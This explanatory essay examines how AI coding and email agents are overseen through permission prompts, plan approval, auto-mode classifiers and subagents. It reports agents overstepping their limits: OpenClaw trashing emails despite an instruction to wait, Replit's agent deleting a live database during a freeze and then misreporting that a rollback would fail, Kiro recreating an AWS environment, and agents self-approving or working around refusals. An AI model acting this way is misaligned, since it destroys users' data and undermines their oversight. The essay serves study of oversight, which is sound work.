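Anthropic's ordinary Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. In one case it created an email draft, and when the researchers asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to prevent this except by removing access to the tool. In Cowork, a user who had granted access to a folder could not withdraw it. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session still had it when reopened. ChatGPT's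 agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or an AI reviewer that users can barely see or control. They also surveyed 21 systems, mostly from research papers, that let users set permissions. The recurring aims were little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement, but no system fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission later, whereas most of the commercial agents did. The products may have changed since the tests, but in June a user could read every setting correctly and still be wrong about who was approving what.

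### Was the new default a quiet change?

A week before auto mode became the default for paid Claude Code users, Anthropic published its reasons for the change, including tests in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did. *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) reported the change in the trade press four days before it took effect.

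In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user objected to an "Enable Auto-review" box that was already ticked in an approval prompt. Anyone who clicked Run without unticking it changed the mode for all their work, even if they had chosen a stricter one. A respondent in the thread conceded that the prompt wasn't clear enough about consent.

Claude Code's change was still easy for some people to miss. In the terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of a session. Anthropic asked only people who had saved a preference to make a decision. Developers who were happy with Manual mode had no reason to save it, because it was already the default, so Anthropic treated them like people who had never thought about the setting.

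Some of those developers were probably reviewing carefully. Anthropic had written in an earlier engineering post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and that it was meant for people who were skipping the prompts. Yet Anthropic automatically switched people who had left Manual in place, while those who had saved bypass mode as their default kept it unless they agreed to change. Anthropic defends this by saying that most people in Manual mode weren't reviewing carefully, and its June figures on allow-rules support that. This justifies the default for a typical user, but Anthropic should have asked careful users before switching them.

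People who don't use Claude Code themselves but rely on someone who does were the least likely to notice the change. A manager or client may have agreed to the tool because it asked before changing anything. The notice appears on the developer's screen, so unless the developer mentions it, the manager or client has no reason to think anything is different.

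## How can a multi-step run turn a request for advice into action?

Even if a developer changes no settings, a multi-step run can take far more action than they asked for. One approved plan may cover dozens of choices the developer never saw. An agent may pass its permissions to other agents for work the developer didn't have in mind when granting them. The instruction to wait may be lost during a long session, or the agent may not follow it. An output meant as a proposal may trigger other software that carries it out.

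### One yes for the whole plan

Suppose the developer with the failing test starts by asking for advice on why the test fails and how the agent would fix it. Claude Code's plan mode suits this question because it leaves the source code unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the agent hands the research to a read-only subagent, which keeps the details out of the main conversation. The plan may therefore rest on a summary of files that the developer has never opened.

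The plan has four lines: update an outdated login library, adapt auth.ts to the new version, make the same change in the other files that use the library, and run the tests again. The developer reads it, agrees, and lets the agent start without further prompts. The agent then takes 20 actions (the numbers are invented):

- 1 installs the new library;
- 12 edit auth.ts and eleven other files that use the library;
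- 3 edit tests that the new version has broken;
- 2 delete files that look unused;
- 1 changes how long users stay logged in;
- 1 adds a column to a database table.

The plan covers the first 13. Nobody has considered the other seven, and how long users stay logged in is a security decision. The agent hasn't broken a rule, since the developer approved the job and the settings allow each step.

A longer plan would have helped only a little. The agent found the three broken tests after the update, for instance, so it had to deal with them as it went. Any plan for unfamiliar code will leave gaps like this.

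Approving a plan can still be better than answering 20 prompts that each show one fragment of the work. The plan shows where the work is heading, so a developer who doesn't want to update the library at all can say so before anything changes. But approving the plan is poor evidence that the developer would have agreed to the seven extra actions.

### Judgements per action

One way to compare these arrangements is to count the real human judgements in each. A developer who is prompted before each of the 20 actions makes up to 20 judgements, while one who carefully reviews and approves a plan makes a single judgement that covers everything in it.

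Now suppose the company has five services that use the same library, and the developer approves a plan to update them all. An orchestrator gives each service to a subagent, which takes 20 actions.

| Arrangement | Actions | Human judgements, at most | Judgements per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for each action | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| One approved plan | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |
| One approved plan, five subagents | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |

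These figures are maximums, since approvals given without reading don't count. A careful review at the end would add one to each row, provided the developer could still undo the work. If the five subagents asked for approval before every action, the ratio would stay at 1, but the developer would have 100 prompts to answer.

When agents work in parallel, a developer also has less time to notice a mistake. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that subagents can run at the same time, so the whole job takes only as long as its slowest part. If each action takes six seconds and the developer checks after a minute, a single agent will have taken 10 actions, and five subagents will have taken 50.

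A weakness of the ratio is that it counts correcting a comment and deleting a folder as one action each. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged case from September 2026 in which Claude Code deleted an average of about 466 files a second. A single command can do that much damage. The ratio works better for comparing two ways of doing the same job. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from 695 incidents. They find that what people can do about a failure depends on how much the agent completes between points of user involvement.

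### Permissions that pass to another agent

An orchestrator passes on the user's permissions more reliably than the user's wishes. In Claude Code, the model decides when to start a subagent, and the built-in ones inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them. If a custom subagent's definition lists no tools, it gets every tool available to subagents. But a subagent normally starts without the earlier conversation. Apart from standing instructions and project files, it knows only what the orchestrator writes in its prompt. (The exception is a *fork*, a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation.)

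Suppose the developer saved an allow-rule last month for a command that resets a test database. Today a colleague is using that database, so the developer tells the agent to leave it alone and then asks for the login update. The orchestrator hands part of the update to a subagent. The allow-rule applies to the subagent automatically, but the subagent receives the developer's instruction only if the orchestrator passes it on. Otherwise, the subagent could reset the database without asking for approval, and it would not have disobeyed any instruction it received.

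Developers can reduce this risk by giving a subagent fewer tools. For example, Anthropic describes a documentation reviewer that can only read and search files. Developers can also put lasting limits in the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, which most subagents load by default. Two built-in research subagents don't load it, but they can't edit files.

Agents can inherit permissions from people too. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report on a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a customer-facing system, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its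 AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions. The engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, although such changes normally required it.

Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It says the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action.

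The newspaper reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the incident had happened elsewhere in the company.

Both explanations of the December outage can be true. A role with too many permissions is an access-control mistake whether or not an AI uses it. But a company gives an engineer broad access partly because it trusts that engineer to know when not to use it, and the agent got the access without having earned that trust. Amazon did not explain in its statement whether somebody had turned off Kiro's default or approved the deletion.

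Wang and colleagues say Kiro bypassed a two-person sign-off, which sounds as if the agent got around a working control. According to the Financial Times, the control didn't apply to these engineers. AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which fits better with the Financial Times's account.

Restricting an agent to advice wouldn't remove every risk. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that crashes of Amazon's retail site followed "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Here too, the cause is disputed. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference disappeared before a meeting about them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

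### An instruction to wait that went missing

In February 2026, Summer Yue asked an AI agent for advice about email. Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job was to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a person's computer and accounts. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that OpenClaw had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox.

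Yue then pointed it at her real inbox. She asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The real inbox was much larger. Reading it filled the model's *context window*, the amount of text the model can take in at once. To let the model continue, OpenClaw replaced the earlier part of the session with a summary, a step called *context compaction*. According to Yue, the summary left out the instruction to wait.

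The agent started clearing the inbox. A comment on one of its commands described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and shut down its processes. It had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

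The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes an attempt to delete the emails. That may be the more careful wording, since people can often recover deleted mail from the trash or an archive.

Compaction is a likely explanation, but nobody has confirmed it. Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. In a reply that appears in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wondered whether she had missed one.

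The agent also apologized, saying that it remembered the rule and had violated it. If that were accurate, the agent had never lost the rule. But Yue's question had just restated the rule, so the model could have produced the apology from the question alone.

A user's rule is more likely to survive compaction if it is saved in OpenClaw's memory file. Compaction can remove an instruction from the chat but leaves that file intact, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a further safeguard, in which OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before compaction. This helps only if the model classifies "wait for my approval" as important. In Yue's case, the agent reported that it added the rule to its memory after the damage.

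Yue's attempts to stop the agent may have failed partly because of their wording. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". None of the messages in her screenshot was just that word, so the software may have passed them to the model as ordinary conversation.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after weeks of success on the test inbox. That inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction, so more testing on it wouldn't have exposed the problem.

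### What agents do without their limits

Later in 2026, Ying, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested this kind of failure directly in *The Missing Boundary*. They ran five models through 1,800 simulated runs. Every task was legitimate, and the agent could always finish safely or ask for help. In one task, its instructions were to prepare a plan for undoing a failed software release but not carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check failed.

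The researchers varied three factors:

- **Pressure:** some tasks came with added urgency, such as a deadline.
- **Missing limits:** in some runs, a summary replaced the conversation partway through and left out what the agent must not do.
- **Opportunity:** in some runs, the agent had a working tool for the forbidden action.

An unauthorised action counted as a failure only if it had an effect in the simulated environment. Actions that were only considered, or that the environment blocked, didn't count.

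The first 1,200 runs covered six kinds of work, including email and calendars, and every combination of the three factors. Each figure below comes from 300 runs, half of them under pressure.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in context | 0% | 9% |
| Limits missing | 0% | 55% |

The two zeros follow from the definition, because an agent can't cause a forbidden effect when no forbidden action is available. Comparing 9% with 55% is more informative. Pressure made less difference. When the limits were missing and the action was available, pressure raised the failure rate from 49% to 61%, though one of the five models failed slightly less often.

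The researchers then tested agents on ten other kinds of work, always under pressure and with a forbidden action available. Agents failed in 62% of 250 runs without the limits, and in none of 250 runs of the same tasks with the limits in view.

To test whether compaction itself caused the failures, Ying and colleagues compared three versions of four tasks, with 100 runs of each version. The failure rate was 0% with the full conversation, 0% with a summary that kept the limits, and 87% with a summary that omitted them. The 87% comes from runs already included in the earlier 250, and the four tasks are the ones with the highest failure rates. The new result is the 0% for the summary that kept the limits, so shortening a session seems to be safe in these tasks if the summary keeps them.

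These rates don't estimate how often agents exceed their limits in real use. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary compaction drops them, and the agents worked in a simulated environment with no real accounts or servers. The results make Yue's explanation more plausible, since a missing instruction can be enough to produce this behaviour, but they can't confirm what happened in her inbox.

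In at least one task, the summary without limits left out the prohibitions and also changed the objective. The original request was to *prepare* a plan for undoing the release. The summary gave the objective as getting the service working again and mentioned that a way to do so was available. An agent that reads only this summary can't tell that anyone wanted advice. One model, hy4-preview, changed the live system, which was roughly in line with its new instructions. Given the same objective with the limits restored, it asked the release owner for permission.

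Without limits, the models' failure rates across the ten kinds of work ranged from 30% for hy4-preview to 92% for minimax-m2.7. In one task involving five abusive accounts, two models worked from the same incomplete summary. hy4-preview asked for approval before suspending the accounts, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended all of them. Some models evidently check before a drastic step even when no visible rule requires it, though none of the five models did so reliably.

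Someone following the agents' status messages would have had little warning. In one run, the agent reported that it was holding back a software release, then published it on the next turn.

### An instruction that wasn't enough

The 9% in the table came from agents that still had their limits in context, so keeping an instruction there doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. A real example may be a July 2025 incident in which the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. According to Fortune (2025), it deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

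The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't restore the data. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer.

The agent's explanation was that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. Like OpenClaw's apology, this is text a model produced afterwards in response to a question, and it doesn't establish the cause. It's also unclear from Fortune's account whether the instruction was still in the agent's context. But the agent clearly still had a working connection to the live data, so the freeze held only if the agent obeyed it.

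Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with changes that depend less on the agent following instructions. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which Masad said would prevent such a deletion "categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. This separation limits what the agent can do, so it can protect live data even if the model loses or disregards an instruction. Replit also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode for planning and chat only. Users who wanted only advice could then select that mode instead of relying on an instruction in the conversation.

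### Proposals that carry themselves out

Even an agent that stops exactly where it should can produce an output that takes effect without anyone's decision. Suppose the developer asks for a proposed fix to the failing test, and the agent puts one in a pull request. The company's other software might then do the following:

1. A testing service notices the pull request and runs the tests.
2. The tests pass, so a rule merges the change into the project.
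3. The merge starts a script that puts the new version on the live website.

The pull request was only a suggestion, but automated rules merge and deploy it, and a few minutes later customers are using the result. Whoever wrote those rules, perhaps years ago and with trusted colleagues in mind, hasn't looked at this change. Merging and deploying therefore add two actions to the earlier count but no human judgements. The developer who asked for a proposal may not know the rules exist.

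Automated tests are a particularly poor substitute for a reviewer here because the agent's task was to make a failing test pass. If the agent did this by weakening the test, the testing service will approve a change that a reviewer would have wanted to stop.

Timers can also lead an agent to treat a note as a task. Shapira and colleagues describe OpenClaw's *heartbeat*, which by default prompts the agent every 30 minutes to follow a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention, for example by answering an email or running a script. The agent can edit this checklist. If it adds "update the login library" as an idea to raise with the developer, the model may read that line as a task at the next heartbeat.

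This seems to have been rare in early 2026. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 for two weeks, and people prompted most of what the agents did. The agents seldom used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue a goal by themselves, and they usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Both features were unreliable during the study, which may partly explain why the agents seldom used them this way. Even after an update fixed some of the faults, the researchers didn't see the agents use them to pursue goals unprompted. Newer models may use these features more readily.

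## Does approving each action keep a person in charge?

A simple safeguard against unwanted actions is to make the agent ask for approval before everything it does. If it can't act until a person says yes, that person seems to control all of its actions.

Suppose the agent repairing auth.ts gets tangled in its own edits and asks to run `git reset --hard`, a command that discards changes nobody has yet committed to the project's history. Those changes include two hours of the developer's own work. Approval protects that work only if four things are true:

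1. The developer reads the prompt.
2. The developer understands it, which here means knowing that the command throws edits away.
3. The developer can judge it, which takes remembering that the uncommitted work is there.
4. The developer is willing to refuse, even with the agent waiting and a deadline at five o'clock.

If any of these fails, the agent can get permission without the developer having made a real judgement.

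### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic tested this in 2026 with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study. They knew somebody was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the answer. (Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.)

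The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

This decline looks like *approval fatigue*. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how users who have approved many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked fast from the start.

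Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. At their average rate, they would have refused about 16. Perhaps the commands that got past the classifier looked harmless to people too.

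The 943 figure may not apply to every arrangement. Someone who saw only the few requests a classifier flagged as doubtful might read them more carefully, or less carefully because they trusted the classifier.

### How far the experiment carries

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed pay less attention in a controlled environment, and 31% of survey respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A developer with two hours of uncommitted work might well catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

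Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that everyone catches about one in seven dangerous commands, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them. The difference matters to a careful developer deciding whether to give up the prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and a set of commands that happened to suit the classifier would inflate its score. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%. Some of those cases were in the set because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch such actions in real work. The catch rate also doesn't measure false alarms, since a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

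Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But it points the same way, and these users had real work at stake.

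I expect the true figure for developers at work to be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to match the classifier's figure.

### Careful people

Wu and colleagues found that even among developers who review code carefully, 61% often approve some type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers surveyed, a difference small enough to be chance.

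Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and face more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

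Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show which lines have changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

All of this evidence comes from developers' own accounts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of those who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. People could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the real share is probably higher.

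### What a 97% approval rate can't show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in an earlier Anthropic post. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many people click reflexively. That may be true, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, because careful people would also approve most commands, since most are harmless.

Two hypothetical developers each review the same 1,000 prompts, five of which are dangerous. The first reads them all and refuses the five dangerous ones and 25 unnecessary ones. The second refuses 30 more or less at random, whenever the agent becomes annoying. Both approve 97%, but the second will probably approve all five dangerous commands. Telling the two developers apart requires knowing which prompts should have been refused, which is why Anthropic's planted command is useful.

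The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more than commands. They would have good reason to, since a plan arrives before the work starts and describes it in ordinary language, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better one. A command prompt interrupts work already under way, often with a line of code that takes effort to decipher.

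But a plan also offers more to object to. Suppose a developer dislikes 3% of an agent's choices, and a plan contains 16 independent choices. The chance that the developer dislikes at least one of them is 1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup>, or about 39%. Nobody has counted the choices in a typical plan, and the match depends on my choice of 16. Still, the same level of scrutiny could produce both rejection rates.

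### Understanding what a prompt means

A person may read every word of an approval prompt and still approve an action that breaks their own rule. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks ordinary, so nothing in the prompt shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

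The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four prompt designs:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 57% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 68% | 23 seconds |
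| Also the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 77% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 82% | 33 seconds |

Better information clearly helped, but decisions took longer. Fifty decisions would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 with the last design. The benefit of reorganising the facts is less certain than the benefit of supplying them. The last two designs differed by only 10 approvals out of 120, and the researchers' estimate is compatible with no difference.

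Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The people and requests were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The volunteers only had to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. A developer approving commands has other work to do and may see nothing dangerous for weeks.

### Judging whether it is right

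A developer can understand a request and still lack the knowledge to judge it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers rarely watched their agents in real time and did most checking afterwards. To save effort, some treated a good plan as evidence of what the agent had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed the agent's explanations for signs of trouble.

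In unfamiliar areas, the developers tended to trust the agent because they had little else to go on. One, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month before, shipped a feature in it after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". Someone new to a language may not recognize a mistake in it, even when reading every line.

The study is small, and 12 of the participants worked at the same company as the researchers. Participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may explain why they saw little need to watch. But one avoided shortcuts and insisted on reading and approving every line of code that would join a larger system.

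Some actions may have no agreed right answer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports only moderate agreement among reviewers about which of 125 agent actions were risky, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement makes it harder to measure reviewers' accuracy, but it is also a reason to ask the person whose files are at stake, because an outsider can't know how much risk that person is willing to take.

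### Being willing to say no

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested what people do when a request clearly goes beyond the task. The participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an AI agent through the simulated day on which self-written rules blocked the least overreach. Of the agent's 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, seven went beyond what its task required.

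People who approved each action blocked 60% of the overreach. In a second group, a model reviewed actions first and sent doubtful ones to the person. It sent all seven overreaching actions, and people blocked 54% of them. The group that wrote rules had mostly told the agent to ask.

Approving an action in this study wasn't necessarily a mistake. When asked about every action, 88% of participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Participants evidently distinguished between requests, and some accepted more help than they had asked for.

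Other approvals are harder to explain that way. Before the simulated day began, participants said which of these actions they would never want an agent to take. When agents in the rule-writing group later asked to take those actions, people approved 24 of 56 requests. People may change their minds for good reasons, but it is also harder to turn down a real request that needs only a click than a hypothetical one. Mitchell and colleagues point to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to anchoring, where seeing the system's decision before forming one's own makes agreement more likely. A permission prompt creates the conditions for both, because the agent has already chosen the action when the person sees it.

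Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including those who blocked the least overreach. Feeling in charge is therefore poor evidence that a permission system works.

Time pressure makes refusal harder still. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that, with three hours to deliver something, they would ship the code without reading any of it if it worked when tested. Refusing may not stop the agent, either. After another practitioner refused several of Codex's requests, it stopped asking and carried on another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The agent may have found a harmless alternative, but refusing a command can mean "don't do it this way" or "don't do it at all", and the usual prompt doesn't distinguish between them.

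### Does somebody check later?

A developer might accept cursory approval of each action because somebody will review the code before it is merged. That review wouldn't restore the lost uncommitted work, and it may be cursory too.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, compared pull requests to the same open-source projects over the same period. Among merged pull requests, 79% of those that people wrote with an AI agent received no comment or review from another person, compared with 20% of those written without AI. The researchers suspect that people gave the AI easier tasks, which would need less discussion, but they didn't test this.

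By contrast, people had commented on or reviewed nearly all the merged pull requests that AI accounts submitted. Reviewers may assume that a person whose name is on the work has already checked it, when that person may have been relying on the reviewers to do so.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents' pull requests received reviews slightly more often than people's did in the same projects, but 58% of the aghents' reviewed pull requests had reviews only from other agents. People can also inspect a change without leaving a comment, so the lack of a recorded review doesn't prove that nobody looked. When people do review AI-generated code, they may work harder. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review for such code.

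Reviewers can also become less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. Among those whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points, 65% became more likely to approve.

### Replace the prompt or redesign it?

Anthropic's solution is to let a classifier make most of these decisions. I think the evidence supports this for routine commands. A developer who approves nearly everything loses little by handing over the decisions, and the classifier checks the fiftieth command as well as the first. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval fails, but he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

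However, a classifier that catches more dangerous commands doesn't put the person in charge, because it applies a general standard of danger rather than the user's particular wishes. When Anthropic examined the classifier's mistakes, it found that in most of them the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (the pull request) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The user can easily settle that question, so it is worth interrupting them to ask.

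Mitchell and colleagues instead recommend redesigning human review with deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers, and training people to recognise their own fatigue. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that better prompts can help, but their best design still let through 24% of unsafe requests in a session of about 20 minutes. Whether people would keep reading such prompts for months is unknown.

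Asking less often should help with fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets 500, and argues that the first will read each more carefully. Yan's experiment suggests that this isn't sufficient. Automated review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, yet people approved slightly more of the overreach than those who saw every action. (Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment hardly tests the benefit of going from 500 to five.)

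The remaining prompts should therefore also include the facts a person needs. Before a command like `git reset --hard`, Anthropic now shows its classifier whether the project has uncommitted work. The developer in the opening example needed the same information. The prompt "this will discard your changes to six files" would be much harder to misjudge than the command alone.

Companies can also test whether their approvals work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests planting proposals that contain a serious error and blocking them before they take effect. The share of these that reviewers catch is a better measure of whether approvals work than the number of proposals they approve. If reviewers catch almost none, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its setting indicates.

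Automated and human review can work together if they handle different decisions. A classifier can check small commands, while people decide on plans, irreversible steps and cases where only they know what they meant. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. To do this, a developer can stay in auto mode and add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before running certain commands, such as the one that deploys a website. Switching to Manual mode would bring back the prompts for every minor command and the fatigue they cause.

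## Why do people lose track of what mode a system is in?

Choosing between Manual and auto mode only helps a developer who knows which one is on. People lose track of modes even on simple machines. For example, a microwave's number keys might set the cooking time unless somebody has pressed "Timer", in which case they set a kitchen timer. Someone who doesn't notice that the microwave is in timer mode could put in a bowl of soup, type 2:00 and press Start, then hear the beep two minutes later and find the soup still cold.

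This is a *mode error*, which means doing what would be right in one mode when the system is in another. It happens when the same keys do different things in different modes and the person has lost track of which mode is on. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, therefore describe it as a breakdown of the person and the machine together. The cook should have checked the display, but the mistake would have been much harder to make with separate timer keys.

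### Modes that change without a command

Early research on mode errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which only responded to what the user typed. Sarter and Woods studied airline pilots, whose flight management systems can follow a programmed route from takeoff to landing, changing mode along the way. Some changes happen when the aircraft reaches an altitude the pilot entered earlier. Others protect the aircraft. For example, if the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 asks for too fast a climb in one mode, the system switches to another that keeps the airspeed safe.

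Besides reading the current mode correctly, pilots therefore need *mode awareness*, which Sarter and Woods define as the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Pilots can also go wrong by doing nothing while the automation carries on in a mode they don't know about, whereas a mode error in a word processor did no harm until the user typed something.

Even a pilot's own command can change the mode unexpectedly. Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. By their account, the pilot selected a lower altitude without expecting this to change the mode. But because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, the input also started a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle and the automation ignores any altitude limits in the flight program. The crew discovered what had happened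 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested mode awareness by having 20 airline pilots fly a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 simulator. Fourteen of the pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training. The researchers asked questions during quiet periods and introduced problems at chosen moments.

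Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked each of 20 pilots how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the engines to takeoff power. If a pilot only pulls the levers back, the levers move forward again, so the pilot also has to disconnect the automatic throttle. Sixteen pilots left this step out. Sarter and Woods conclude that 65% of the pilots did not understand how the automatic throttle behaved during takeoff, and that another 15% knew but didn't apply what they knew. One of the four who responded correctly at once didn't know why the step mattered.

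Two labels on the cockpit display distinguish these situations. "N1" means the automatic throttle is controlling the power, and "THR HOLD" means the pilot can now move the levers by hand. Five pilots could predict that both would appear during takeoff, twelve named only one, and three named neither.

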